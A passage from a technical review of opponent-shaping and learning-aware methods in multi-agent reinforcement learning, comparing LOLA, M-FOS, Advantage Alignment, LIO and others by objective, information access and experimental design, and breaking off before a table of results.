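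POLA, or proximal LOLA, corrects a separate fault. LOLA follows gradients with respect to parameters, so its update can change two identical policies differently if their parameters differ. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave a single LOLA update to each of two neural networks with different weights but identical policies. The resulting policies were very different. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA learned tit-for-tat when the policy was a simple table of probabilities, but often learned to defect when the policy was a neural network.

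POLA chooses the new parameters θ₁′ that minimise

L₁(new policy, co-player's response) + β · D(old policy, new policy)

Here D measures how much the action probabilities change, β sets the penalty for changing them, and the co-player's expected response is the solution to a problem of the same form. Because the formula depends only on behaviour, two agents with the same policy get the same update. The exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so POLA approximates it with many gradient steps. POLA keeps the shaping term, so it does not solve the tandem problem.

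Zhao and colleagues chose not to compare POLA with inequity aversion, social value orientation and other methods that modify the objective, because such methods can learn to cooperate unconditionally, which is usually a dominated strategy for a selfish agent. The choice is sensible if the goal is reciprocity, but it leaves open which kind of method would work better for a designer who only wants cooperation.

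### Return over a co-player's lifetime

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, so it can't evaluate longer plans. For example, an agent might do better by accepting losses for ten episodes while it teaches its partner to cooperate, then collecting the gains for the next ninety.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treat the whole learning process as a game of its own, called a meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is one episode of the original game. The state consists of both agents' policies, the agent's move is to choose its policy for the next episode, and its reward is the return from that episode. The method, M-FOS, maximises

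J = V₁(θ₁(0), θ₂(0)) + V₁(θ₁(1), θ₂(1)) + … + V₁(θ₁(T), θ₂(T))

where the co-player's learning rule f determines each new policy, θ₂(t + 1) = f(θ₁(t), θ₂(t)). In the matrix games, T was 100. M-FOS doesn't differentiate through f. It plays out many lifetimes and reinforces whatever led to a high total, using standard reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm.

Shaper optimises the same total with a simpler design. M-FOS uses one policy to play and another to decide how to change the first between episodes, whereas Shaper uses a single policy whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. Khan and colleagues train it with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and move toward those that score well.

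*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) also uses a single policy with a long memory, but trains it with gradients. Its method, COALA-PG, accounts for the fact that a practical co-player updates its policy after a batch of B episodes played in parallel. If B is 100, an agent's action in one episode affects that episode at full strength. It also changes the co-player's next update by about a hundredth, but the co-player then uses the updated policy in all 100 episodes of the next batch. The two effects are therefore of similar size, and an agent that looks only at its own episode will miss almost all of the second one.

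COALA-PG therefore credits each action with

(1/B) · (later rewards in the same episode of the same game) + (1/B) · (rewards from all later episodes in all B games)

and adds up these signals over the batch instead of averaging them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the slope of the lifetime return. M-FOS, they argue, gives too much weight to the current episode and so tends to lose the signal about shaping. When a test finds that COALA-PG beats M-FOS, then, the cause may be a better estimate of a similar objective and not a better objective.

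### Learning awareness without a special objective

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), a similar group at Google, dropped the lifetime objective in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained sequence models, networks that choose each action based on everything so far in the episode. Each agent maximised its own return in a single episode of 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. It played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated strategy that responded only to the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had.

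Agents trained against many different strategies learned to cooperate with each other. To do well against so many strategies, an agent has to work out within the episode what its partner is doing and adapt. This is in-context learning, since the agent's behaviour changes while its parameters stay the same. The agent therefore learns quickly within an episode and slowly through updates to its parameters, and the slow updates can shape the partner's fast learning.

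Two further experiments support this explanation. Agents that trained only with other learning agents ended up defecting. So did agents that were told who their partner was at the start of each episode and so didn't need to find out. Each condition had ten training runs. The cooperating agents had the same objective as an ordinary self-interested learner, so whether a method is learning-aware depends on memory and the choice of training partners as well as the objective.

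### Advantage Alignment and the partner's payoff

Another line of work avoids simulating learning steps by assuming that a co-player prefers actions with higher returns. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, model the co-player's probability of choosing action b in state s as

π₂(b | s) ≈ exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

where Q₂(s, b) is the return the co-player can expect after action b, and the sum runs over all its possible actions. That return depends on how the agent will respond. If the agent retaliates against defection, it lowers Q₂ for defecting and makes the co-player less likely to defect. LOQA adds this influence to the agent's policy gradient.

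Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce the idea to a short formula. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is the difference between the return expected after taking it and the return expected from the state in general. An ordinary policy gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A₁ at time t with

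A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t)

where the sum runs over earlier times k < t, A₂ is the co-player's advantage and β sets the strength of shaping. The bracket is a fading record of how well things have gone for the agent so far. If the record is positive, the formula favours actions that help the co-player, and if it is negative, it favours actions that hurt the co-player. Agents trained this way play something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

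The formula resembles the one a prosocial reward produces. An agent trained on r₁ + c · r₂, its own reward plus a fixed multiple c of its co-player's, has the advantage A₁ + c · A₂. Advantage Alignment has the same form, with βγ times the record in place of c. But this weight changes from step to step and can become negative, so the agent favours actions that benefit its co-player only while the record is positive.

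*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* splits the record into its average, b, and the variation around it. The average part adds βγb · A₂ to the agent's advantage. If βγb equals 1, this is the same term that training on the sum of both rewards would add. With perfect estimates of future returns, b would be zero, because advantages average out to zero. During training, though, the estimates lag behind an improving policy, so results are better than expected and b is positive. Advantage Alignment therefore begins with a bias toward the agents' combined reward, and the bias fades as the estimates catch up.

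The strength β also behaves somewhat like a prosocial weight. In Commons Harvest, Duque and colleagues found that most runs with β = 0.5 produced greedy agents that ate apples as fast as they could. With β = 1, agents guarded their own patches and ate with some restraint. With β = 2, they rotated among the patches and left enough apples for regrowth. This gave the group its highest return, but greedy newcomers could easily exploit these agents, as they can exploit agents trained with a large prosocial weight.

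Duque and colleagues also claim that, unlike a large prosocial weight, their method preserves every Nash equilibrium. This is true of equilibria without randomness, but it can fail when players randomise. Their proof assumes that an agent's advantages are zero in equilibrium, because all the actions it actually plays are equally good for it. That holds for the agent's own actions, averaged over what the co-player might do, but the formula uses the advantages of joint actions, which can differ from zero when players randomise. In repeated Chicken, for example, two agents can be in equilibrium by randomising in the same way every round. After a round in which the co-player cooperated, the agent's record tends to be positive, and its own cooperation would help the co-player, so the extra term pushes it to cooperate more and away from the equilibrium.

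### Methods in both families

Reciprocator puts a similar product into the reward itself. It keeps a running balance of how much a co-player's actions have raised or lowered the agent's expected return, and gives the agent a bonus equal to that balance multiplied by the effect of the agent's current action on the co-player's expected return. The bonus is positive when the agent helps a helpful co-player or harms a harmful one. This is reward shaping, but the bonus is meant to increase the co-player's return from helpful actions, so that a co-player who is an ordinary learner will choose them more often.

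Advantage Alignment's record includes everything that went well for the agent, whatever the cause, while Reciprocator's balance includes only the co-player's influence. An agent can also plan to earn Reciprocator's future bonuses, but it can't plan for Advantage Alignment's term, which exists only in the agent's update. Still, it would be odd to put the two methods in separate categories just because the product is called a reward in one and an advantage in the other.

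LIO shapes the co-player's reward instead. Each agent has a payment function, with parameters ψ, that determines how much it pays a co-player for each action. The co-player is a naive learner, and it trains on its original payoff plus the payments:

θ₂′ = θ₂ + δ · ∂(V₂ + payments)/∂θ₂

The paying agent then asks how ψ affects its own return after this step. By the chain rule, the answer is

∂V₁/∂θ₂′ · ∂θ₂′/∂ψ

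LIO adjusts ψ in this direction, subject to a penalty for giving too much reward. The expression has the same structure as LOLA's shaping term. The first factor measures what the agent would gain from a change in the co-player's policy, and the second measures the agent's influence on that policy. A LOLA agent exerts this influence through its moves in the game, and a LIO agent through the rewards it gives. The agent giving rewards stays selfish, so a good LIO score doesn't show that the agents have come to value one another's payoffs. The score also depends on a channel for giving rewards that the original game lacks.

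### Does a lifetime objective change the game?

In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) object that M-FOS "changes the game and is not comparable" to their method, which learns a single policy. Khan and colleagues make much the same complaint about reward shaping, which raises the question of whether the two kinds of method alter the game in the same way.

One way to see what a learning-aware method optimises is to pair the agent with a co-player that always defects and never learns. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that weights its co-player's payoff equally with its own will still cooperate, because cooperating is better for it whatever the co-player does. An agent with a lifetime objective will defect once it has recognised its co-player. When θ₂ never changes, each term in the M-FOS sum depends only on the agent's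 policy in that episode, so the agent maximises the total by playing an ordinary best response every time. A lifetime objective therefore leaves the agent's preferences unchanged and affects its behaviour only if the co-player learns or remembers.

The objection is stronger when applied to the available strategies. An agent that remembers earlier episodes can punish a defection from the previous one. A series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas then becomes a repeated game, in which two such agents can sustain cooperation where agents limited to a single episode could only defect. The extra memory matters less if the original game is already repeated many times within an episode, because a single policy can already reciprocate. So the lifetime objective changes the game by lengthening it, but leaves the payoffs the same. An experimenter can allow for this by giving every method the same sequence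 of episodes with the same learning partner.

Best Response Shaping has an altered objective of its own. It trains a second network, called the detective, to find the best response to whatever policy the agent currently has, and the agent maximises its return against the detective. In effect, this extends LOLA's single step to the end of the co-player's learning. Agents trained in this way may still fail to cooperate with copies of themselves, so Aghajohari and colleagues add a self-play term in which the same parameters θ control both players and the agent tries to increase V₁(θ, θ). Its slope is

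∂V₁/∂θ₁ + ∂V₁/∂θ₂

In a symmetric game, the second part equals ∂V₂/∂θ₁, because swapping the players changes nothing. The agent therefore follows the gradient of V₁ + V₂, the sum of both payoffs. The paper proves this equivalence and calls the term self-play with reward sharing. It also tests a version without the term, which allows a cleaner comparison with methods whose agents are purely selfish.

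### How one objective produces both cooperation and extortion

Maximising lifetime return does not favour fair outcomes. In the earlier example, the agent cooperates with probability x after the co-player cooperates and y after it defects. If y = 0, the co-player learns to cooperate as long as x is above 0.5. With x = 1 the agent plays tit-for-tat, and both players end up with −1 per round. With x = 0.6 the co-player still learns to cooperate, but the agent gets −0.6 per round and the co-player gets −1.8, so a selfish agent prefers x = 0.6 to tit-for-tat.

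This is extortion, in which the agent rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile and keeps most of the gains. Game theorists have known since 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can use a zero-determinant extortion strategy to force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs that favours the extorter. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS learned a similar strategy when it trained against a partner that always played a best response.

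Their results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives −1 each and mutual defection −2, show how much depends on the partner:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |

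M-FOS drove the naive learner's payoff below −2, the payoff any player can guarantee itself by always defecting. It did this by alternating between an extortionate policy and plain defection, so the learner's small updates were always one change behind.

The outcome depended on the optimiser even when the game, partner and objective were the same. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both a genetic algorithm and a standard reinforcement learning method, and reported the better result for each pairing. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm produced the exploitative result in the table. The reinforcement learning version scored −1.03 and LOLA scored −1.02, which is almost perfect cooperation.

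Meulemans and colleagues proposed an explanation for why two agents that can each extort others end up cooperating, and Weis and colleagues tested it in stages. They first trained an agent against random strategies until it could adapt to its partner within an episode. They then froze it and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pressured the other into cooperating more, first within episodes and then, as training updated their parameters, across them. On this account, an agent needs adaptable partners to learn to apply pressure and equally capable partners to learn to accept a fair share. M-FOS went through a similar sequence in the self-play experiment, where it began training with only naive learners and copies of itself gradually replaced them.

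When two learning-aware agents pressure each other, both can do badly. In the version of Chicken that Lu and colleagues used, two players drive toward each other. If one swerves, it loses 1 point and the other gains 1, and if neither does, both lose 100. After a single update, LOLA agents usually switched to driving straight ahead, which pressures the other player to learn to swerve. This earned 0.94 against a naive learner. It also worked against an M-FOS agent that started from a random policy, which had to give way and got −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its first policy, it got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96, because usually neither swerved.

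## What must each method know about the other agents?

The two LOLA agents that crash in Chicken have access to each other's parameters and payoffs, but each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. A fair comparison must therefore record both the information a method uses about its co-players and the assumptions it makes about them. Neither can be reliably inferred from whether the method is classed as reward-shaping or learning-aware.

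Like learning-aware methods that read a partner's parameters, reward shaping can require a lot of information about other agents. Inequity aversion, for example, needs every player's payoff at every step. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls such access potentially unrealistic and proposes a reward that doesn't use co-players' payoffs, though the basic version needs access to their policy networks.

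When a method needs its information also matters. During training in a simulator, a designer can freely supply any information about the other agents. After deployment, the agent may meet co-players whose owners disclose nothing. A method that uses other agents' payoffs only in the training reward no longer needs them once training stops. But Hughes and colleagues also give each agent the running payoff totals as an observation, so their trained agents still depend on them.

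### Seven methods compared

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIO, whose agents give one another rewards. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduced Reciprocator. In the table below, the five middle columns describe training and the last column describes deployment.

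| Method | Co-players' actions | Co-players' payoffs | Parameters or gradients | Assumed learning rule | Extra simulation | Still needed in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | No | Yes | No | None | None | Everyone's running payoff totals |
| Social influence | Yes | No | Policy networks, or a fitted model | None | None | Co-players' actions |
| Reciprocator | Yes | Yes | No | None | None | Full game state, everyone's actions |
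| LIO | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a fitted model | Policy-gradient learner | A second episode after each update | Co-players' actions, to set payments |
| LOLA | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a fitted model | Naive learner | None | Nothing beyond ordinary observations |
| M-FOS | Their effects, in Coin Game | No | In matrix games | None | Many lifetimes | Same inputs as in training |
| Shaper | As seen in play | No | No | None | Many lifetimes | Memory of earlier episodes |

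The last cell in LOLA's row applies to an agent that has stopped learning. LOLA is an update rule, so an agent that keeps learning in deployment still needs everything in LOLA's row. M-FOS and Shaper agents, by contrast, can still shape a learning co-player after they stop updating their own parameters.

Shaper needs extensive simulation, though its row in the table otherwise looks the least intrusive. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Shaper to games with three to five players. One lifetime lasted 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds each, and every generation of training tested 100 candidates, so each generation took at least 10 million rounds. The co-players also have to start afresh in each lifetime. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody can repeatedly reset a partially adversarial opponent. A designer with a good simulator of the other agents can reset them, but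 the simulator is itself a source of information about them.

M-FOS has two versions, which require different information about the other agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) explains that in one version the input contains every agent's policy parameters. Lu and colleagues use that version in matrix games, where a policy is only a few probabilities. In Coin Game, their agent instead receives the batch of games from the last episode. Khan and colleagues point out that M-FOS averages over such a batch to get all the information it needs for shaping. Seeing the whole batch is also a form of access, since an agent that sees only one of the parallel games a co-player learns from can't follow that co-player's learning as closely.

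Yang and colleagues argue that LIO's information requirements are harmless. An agent can reward others sensibly only if it can observe what they do, so the information should be available wherever such rewards are possible. This argument is convincing for the others' actions, which LIO's incentive function takes as input along with only the agent's own observation. It is less convincing for the others' observations and payoffs, which LIO's decentralised training also uses. An employer, for example, can see that a job is done without knowing everything the worker gained or gave up by doing it.

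### What LOLA lost without its partner's parameters

Foerster and colleagues tested how much LOLA depends on access. In one version for Coin Game, each agent read its partner's true parameters. In the other, it watched the partner play and chose the parameters θ̂₂ that made the observed moves most likely, by maximising

Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ̂₂)

where aₜ is the partner's move in state sₜ. It kept refitting this model to recent moves, because the partner was learning, and used θ̂₂ in LOLA's update in place of θ₂.

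LOLA's share of own-colour coins fell from about 80% with access to the other agent's parameters to about 60% with a fitted model. Naive learners get about 50%, so access to parameters accounts for roughly two-thirds of LOLA's improvement over naive learning in this game. The results come from ten training runs per condition.

Foerster and colleagues attribute the 20-point loss to the fact that behaviour doesn't reveal a network's parameters. Swapping two neurons along with their connections, for example, changes the parameters but not the policy. The fitted model is therefore always somewhat wrong, which adds noise and bias to the gradient. The size of the loss is specific to one estimation method from 2017 and doesn't show how much hidden parameters hurt performance in general. The test also removed only one input, the partner's parameters. LOLA's shaping term still contained the partner's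 return, though in Coin Game an agent that can see the whole grid could work that out from the coins.

Later methods removed different parts of the requirement. POLA's update no longer depends on how a network stores its policy, although Souly and colleagues still class it with the methods that assume access to parameters. M-FOS and Shaper don't need the learning rule or the co-player's payoffs, but they do need many simulated lifetimes. LOQA and Advantage Alignment no longer predict a learning step, but an agent still needs some estimate of its co-player's returns.

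New scores don't reliably measure this progress against old ones if the versions of the game differ. Zhou and colleagues report that a pair of Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps in Coin Game, against about 2 for LOLA with a fitted model in the 2017 paper. But their version puts two coins on the grid at once instead of one, so agents can score faster whatever method they use.

### Three ways to control access

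**Giving every method the least access** means that each agent sees only what a player would see, so LOLA, LIO and social influence all run with a fitted model of the other agents. This control tests which method would work among strangers. It cannot show whether a method's central idea is sound, because a poor score may come from a poor estimator.

Some methods are undefined under this control. For example, the inequity-aversion formula can't be computed without the other players' payoffs. An agent in Harvest could estimate those payoffs by counting the apples it sees others pick, but it would miss some because its view covers only 15 × 15 squares. Inequity aversion with estimated payoffs is a new method and needs its own row in the results. The original method's entry should be "undefined", since a zero would look like a failure to cooperate.

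Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) handled this reasonably in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two of their baselines needed predefined rules for assigning reputations, so the researchers left both out of the experiments in which agents had to develop such rules from nothing, and compared against them in populations that already had rules.

**Giving every method the most access** means that all methods receive any information that one of them receives. This can reveal that an apparent advantage came from a method's input. In *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails*, Zhu and Chang (2026) trained a hotel-pricing agent to earn revenue while pricing like a competitor that followed a fixed rule. Their method learned from records of the competitor's prices and matched them closely, with a distance of 0.02 between the two price distributions,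 compared with 0.46 for standard reinforcement learning on revenue alone. But a simple copying baseline did about as well as their method when it received the same records. The competitor doesn't learn, so this is not a test of shaping, but the same check applies.

This control's weakness is that a method may have no use for the extra information. A naive learner's update doesn't use its partner's parameters, and adding them to its observations would give it a much larger input to learn from and might make it perform worse. Lu and colleagues say that feeding in whole policies doesn't scale to larger games, which is why M-FOS takes past games as input in Coin Game. A designer also learns little from a win with full access if the agents will have to work without it. Yang and colleagues use a more limited form of the control. They train a central learner on the agents' joint reward, call its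 advantage unfair, and treat its score as an approximate upper limit.

**Running each method at several levels of access** takes the most work and is the most informative. It gives a score at each level and the loss from removing each input. LOLA's two conditions in Coin Game are a small example, and LIO provides another in Escape Room, where one or more players must give up 1 point each to hold a lever so that somebody else can leave through a door and collect 10. LIO agents with full access came close to the best possible totals of 9 points for two players and 8 for three. The version with fitted models also solved both games, and its main loss was slower learning.

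In the social influence experiments, agents could see other agents' latest actions even when those agents were out of view, which might have improved cooperation on its own. The researchers therefore trained a second group with the same visible actions but no influence reward. The extra information helped in both Cleanup and Harvest, and the influence reward eventually raised the group's return further. For the version with a fitted model, the researchers also trained agents that had the model but got no reward from it. The model helped somewhat, and the reward helped more.

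Scores at several levels may not produce a single winner. Suppose method A scores 80 with its partner's parameters and 60 without them, while method B scores 70 and 68. A is better if the designer controls both agents, and B is better otherwise. The levels also don't form a neat scale, because one method may lose access to payoffs and another to parameters, so a report has to name the input it removed. Testing seven methods at four levels with ten runs each takes 280 runs per game. If that is too many, the best single level is the one that matches the intended use. A 2026 tournament of opponent-shaping methods, described in a later section, at least includes a table of what each method could access.

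### When equal inputs suit one method

Giving methods equal access to information about other agents doesn't guarantee them an equal chance to use it. Song and colleagues' method, COOPER, is for populations in which agents meet in random pairs. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent and shares its scores with its neighbours in a network. In the donation game, one agent can give up 0.3 in reward so that its partner gains 0.5. COOPER agents learn both how to score others and how to act on the scores.

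Song and colleagues found that populations of ten COOPER agents did significantly better than populations using LOLA or Advantage Alignment. They say that every baseline received the same raw observation as COOPER. Reputation information made up a substantial part of that observation, and their "likely explanation" for the gap is that the opponent-shaping methods struggled to use it. COOPER has one network module for combining neighbours' opinions and another for updating a score after a direct encounter, while the baselines had to learn from the same numbers without these modules.

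The explanation is plausible, because cooperation failed to emerge when Song and colleagues removed the direct-encounter module from COOPER, even though agents still exchanged opinions. So COOPER itself needs that module to make good use of reputation. But this experiment doesn't directly test LOLA or Advantage Alignment, and there is another possible cause. Both methods work by responding to a partner's behaviour, and in a population of ten, a given pair meets only about five times in a 50-step episode. This leaves little time for one agent to influence another through its own moves.

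Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The first would give LOLA and Advantage Alignment COOPER's modules for processing reputation. If they then performed as well as COOPER, the modules would explain the gap. The second would remove reputation from every agent's observations. If COOPER still performed better, its advantage would have to come from something else. Until someone runs these experiments, the comparison shows that COOPER is a good design for games with reputations, but it is only weak evidence that opponent shaping is a bad design.

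### Missing information and false assumptions

COOPER also depends on agents reporting their opinions truthfully. When Song and colleagues let agents manipulate what they shared, the cooperation rate fell from 0.726 to 0.47. The agents still received every input the method needs, but the inputs were no longer reliable, so restoring access can't fix this problem.

LOLA's assumption that its partner is a naive learner can fail in the same way. An experimenter can measure the effect of missing information by changing the information the agent receives while keeping its partner the same. To measure the effect of a false assumption, the experimenter has to change what the agent assumes and keep its inputs the same. Pairing LOLA with a different partner doesn't quite isolate that effect, because the new partner also plays differently.

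Foerster and colleagues came close to testing whether a more accurate assumption about the partner helps in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They paired an ordinary LOLA agent with a second-order LOLA agent, which correctly assumes that its partner uses ordinary LOLA. The second-order agent averaged −1.17 and its partner −1.14, while two ordinary LOLA agents, each wrong about the other, averaged −1.04. Both agents therefore did slightly worse when one had the more accurate assumption. In Chicken, the false assumption seems to do much more harm, but that comparison is with other pairings, not with a corrected LOLA.

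Second-order LOLA has the same problem. If both agents use it, each still wrongly assumes that its partner is one level simpler, and no finite number of levels makes both assumptions correct. M-FOS avoids this regress because it doesn't model the partner's learning rule.

A false assumption can even promote cooperation. In the earlier example with x, y and q all at 0.5, LOLA's slope for x, its willingness to cooperate after cooperation, was −0.5 + 4η, where η is the step size it expects of its co-player. If the true step size is 0.05, an agent that knows this has a slope of −0.3 and starts to cooperate less, while one that wrongly expects 0.2 has a slope of +0.3 and starts to move toward tit-for-tat. An experimenter who tunes η to get the best score may therefore choose a value that is wrong but improves the result, and should report the co-player's actual step size alongside η.

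Even a partner that ignores everyone else's learning may not take the step LOLA predicts. Zhou and colleagues list several features of modern training that make a partner's learning steps harder to model, including optimisers that adjust the step size for each parameter, learning from randomly chosen past games, and exploration bonuses. They left LOLA out of their Coin Game experiments partly because Reciprocator's learning rule breaks LOLA's assumptions.

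Reward shaping also has hidden assumptions. Inequity aversion assumes that one agent's point is worth the same as another's. Multiplying an agent's payoffs by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best for it, but inequity-averse co-players would respond as if it had become much richer. A LOLA partner would predict that the agent's learning steps will become ten times as large. That prediction is correct for plain gradient ascent but not for Adam, a common optimiser that largely cancels the scale of the gradient. Rescaling one agent's payoffs is therefore an easy way to test assumptions in both families.

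## Can the reward and the learning rule be tested separately?

For many methods, the reward and the learning rule can be tested separately, because an experimenter can change one and keep the other fixed. A reward-shaping method and a learning-aware one differ in both, so ranking them against each other doesn't separate the two effects. Separating them requires a factorial design, which tests every combination of the rewards and learning rules.

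### Crossing the two factors

With two learning rules and three kinds of training reward, the design has six cells:

| | Own payoff | Partly shared reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | Usual baseline | Reward shaping alone | Ordinary team learning |
| **Learning-aware** | Learning awareness alone | Both together | Learning awareness within a team |

Under a common reward, every agent trains on the group's average payoff. The experimenter scores all six cells by the original payoff, regardless of which reward the agents train on.

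The two rows should differ only in learning awareness, so each learning-aware method needs a naive counterpart with the same network, optimiser and observations. Deleting LOLA's shaping term leaves a naive learner. Advantage Alignment becomes an ordinary policy gradient when β is zero. Shaper's counterpart would have to reset its memory after each episode and maximise each episode's return separately. LIO and Reciprocator don't fit the grid, because they influence a co-player's learning through the rewards they add.

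Changing the reward can also change the learning rule by accident. Doubling every training reward doubles a naive learner's slope but quadruples LOLA's shaping term, which is a product of two slopes. Training agents on the sum of two payoffs instead of their average therefore doubles the strength of shaping relative to ordinary learning, so the rewards in all three columns should have a similar scale. A LOLA agent also has to predict its co-player's step from the reward the co-player trains on, or it will predict the wrong step.

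### A two-by-two example

Suppose pairs of agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. These average original payoffs per round are invented:

| Invented scores | Own payoff | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| **Learning-aware** | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Learning awareness adds 1.2 points when agents train on their own payoffs and 0.8 when they train on the shaped reward, so its main effect is the average, 1.0. Shaping adds 0.8 for naive agents and 0.4 for learning-aware ones, so its main effect is 0.6. The interaction is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which means each method adds 0.4 points less when the other is already in use.

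A league table would show only the scores 2.4 and 2.0, a lead of 0.4 for the learning-aware method. That gap always equals the difference between the two main effects, here 1.0 − 0.6, so the gap alone doesn't show how large either effect is. It would also be 0.4 if shaping had no effect, with naive agents scoring 2.0 and learning-aware agents scoring 2.4 whether or not the reward was shaped.

Part of the interaction comes from a ceiling, because no pair can average more than 3. If the two gains added up, the combined cell would score 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 3.2, so the interaction had to be −0.2 or lower, however well the methods work together. Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. If each cell's average has an independent standard error of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1 for each main effect but 0.2 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 0.1 takes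 four times as many runs.

### What a learning-aware agent with a shaped reward tests

What the combined cell tests depends on how much conflict the shaped reward leaves. The earlier LOLA example can show this. In that game, mutual cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection −2, and the agent cooperates with probability x after its co-player has cooperated. Now let both agents put weight w on the other's payoff. Starting from probabilities of 0.5, LOLA's slope for x becomes

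−0.5(1 − 3w) + η(2 − 3w)²

The first part is the ordinary pull toward defection, and the second is the shaping term, with η as the step size LOLA expects of its co-player. A weight of 0.2 and a step size of 0.12 give these slopes:

| Slope for x | w = 0 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| **LOLA** | −0.02 | +0.04 |

Only the agent with both changes starts to cooperate more after cooperation. But the interaction between the slopes is negative, about −0.24, because sharing payoffs also shrinks the shaping term from 4η to 1.96η. Two methods can therefore weaken each other's effect on the gradient and still work only when used together. An experimenter has to state whether an interaction is in slopes, payoffs or cooperation rates.

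Once w exceeds 1/3, the pull toward defection is gone and naive learners cooperate unaided. At w = 0.5 both agents maximise the same return V, and LOLA's shaping term reduces to

η · ∂V/∂θ₂ · ∂²V/∂θ₁∂θ₂ = (η/2) · ∂/∂θ₁ (∂V/∂θ₂)²

When both agents are rewarded with the shared return, the learning-aware update moves an agent toward policies that increase its co-player's gradient, so that the co-player's next learning step raises the shared return by more. This might help a team learn faster, but it can't show whether selfish agents reach cooperation, because neither agent is selfish any more.

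### Three reward modes in Coopetition-Gym

Coopetition-Gym, a benchmark released in May 2026, applies the reward half of this design on a large scale. Its twenty games model relationships that mix cooperation with competition, such as joint ventures and app stores. At each step, two to six agents choose how much of an endowment to contribute. The games come in four groups of five, built around fixed interdependence, trust, collective action and reciprocity.

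The rules that generate payoffs stay fixed while the training reward takes one of three forms. In private mode, each agent trains on its own payoff. In cooperative mode, it trains on the group's average. In integrated mode, it trains on its own payoff plus the other agents' payoffs, with weights that the developers derived from the relationship being modelled. In the game based on a Samsung–Sony joint venture, for example, Sony puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff and Samsung puts 0.64 on Sony's. The developers trained 16 algorithms, including LOLA, in every mode with seven random seeds. The full grid comes to about 6,500 training runs, allowing for one algorithm that needs at least three agents. The whole project, including many extra experiments, cost roughly $10,500 in computing.

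**Rankings changed with the reward.** The developers sort the algorithms into seven independent learners and nine that use centralised training, in which the training process sees every agent's observations even though each agent later acts on its own. In the app-store game, the best independent learner led the best centralised one by 8.1% in private mode. It trailed by 1.7% in integrated mode and 3.5% in cooperative mode. The lead changed hands between private and integrated mode in 11 of the 20 games, and in nine of those it moved the same way as in the app-store game. (One passage in the benchmark's documentation states the direction the other way round, but the figures support this version.)

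The results also depended on the type of game. In integrated mode, centralised training was 4.8% ahead in the fixed-interdependence games, while independent learning was 7.7% ahead in the trust games and 11.8% ahead in the collective-action games. In the reciprocity games, the difference was too small to tell which was better.

The cause of the changes between modes is less clear. In three of the four groups, the formula for the integrated reward also includes a bonus for trust, loyalty or reciprocity, so moving from private to integrated mode may change more than the weight on other agents' payoffs.

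The units are a further problem. The developers compute the share of an algorithm's return that comes from the partner-payoff terms as

(integrated return − private return) / integrated return

The median share was 59.7% in the collective-action games. If each return sums that mode's training reward, part of this share comes from how the rewards are added up. When n agents each earn π and count one another's payoffs in full, each has a training reward of nπ, and the formula gives a share of 1 − 1/n even if no agent's behaviour has changed. The developers report that the share grows with the number of agents at roughly this rate. Scoring every mode by original payoff would remove the ambiguity.

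**An apparent interaction between reward and learning rule turned out to be a numerical fault.** In a game modelled on the Apache software project, three related algorithms produced undefined values in all 78 of their integrated and cooperative runs, while 35 of their 39 private runs finished normally. This made the learning rules seem incompatible with shared rewards. The developers then ran 135 shorter tests with three different learning rates, and every run failed at the same early step, including those in private mode. They attribute the original difference to a longer warm-up before the first update, which let most of the private runs avoid a fault that was present in every mode.

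**The benchmark says little about learning awareness.** The developers class LOLA as an independent learner because each agent has its own policy and no central critic. But none of the other independent learners is learning-aware, so a contest between the independent and centralised groups doesn't test learning awareness. The relevant comparison is between LOLA and a similar learner without it. These are average returns in integrated mode:

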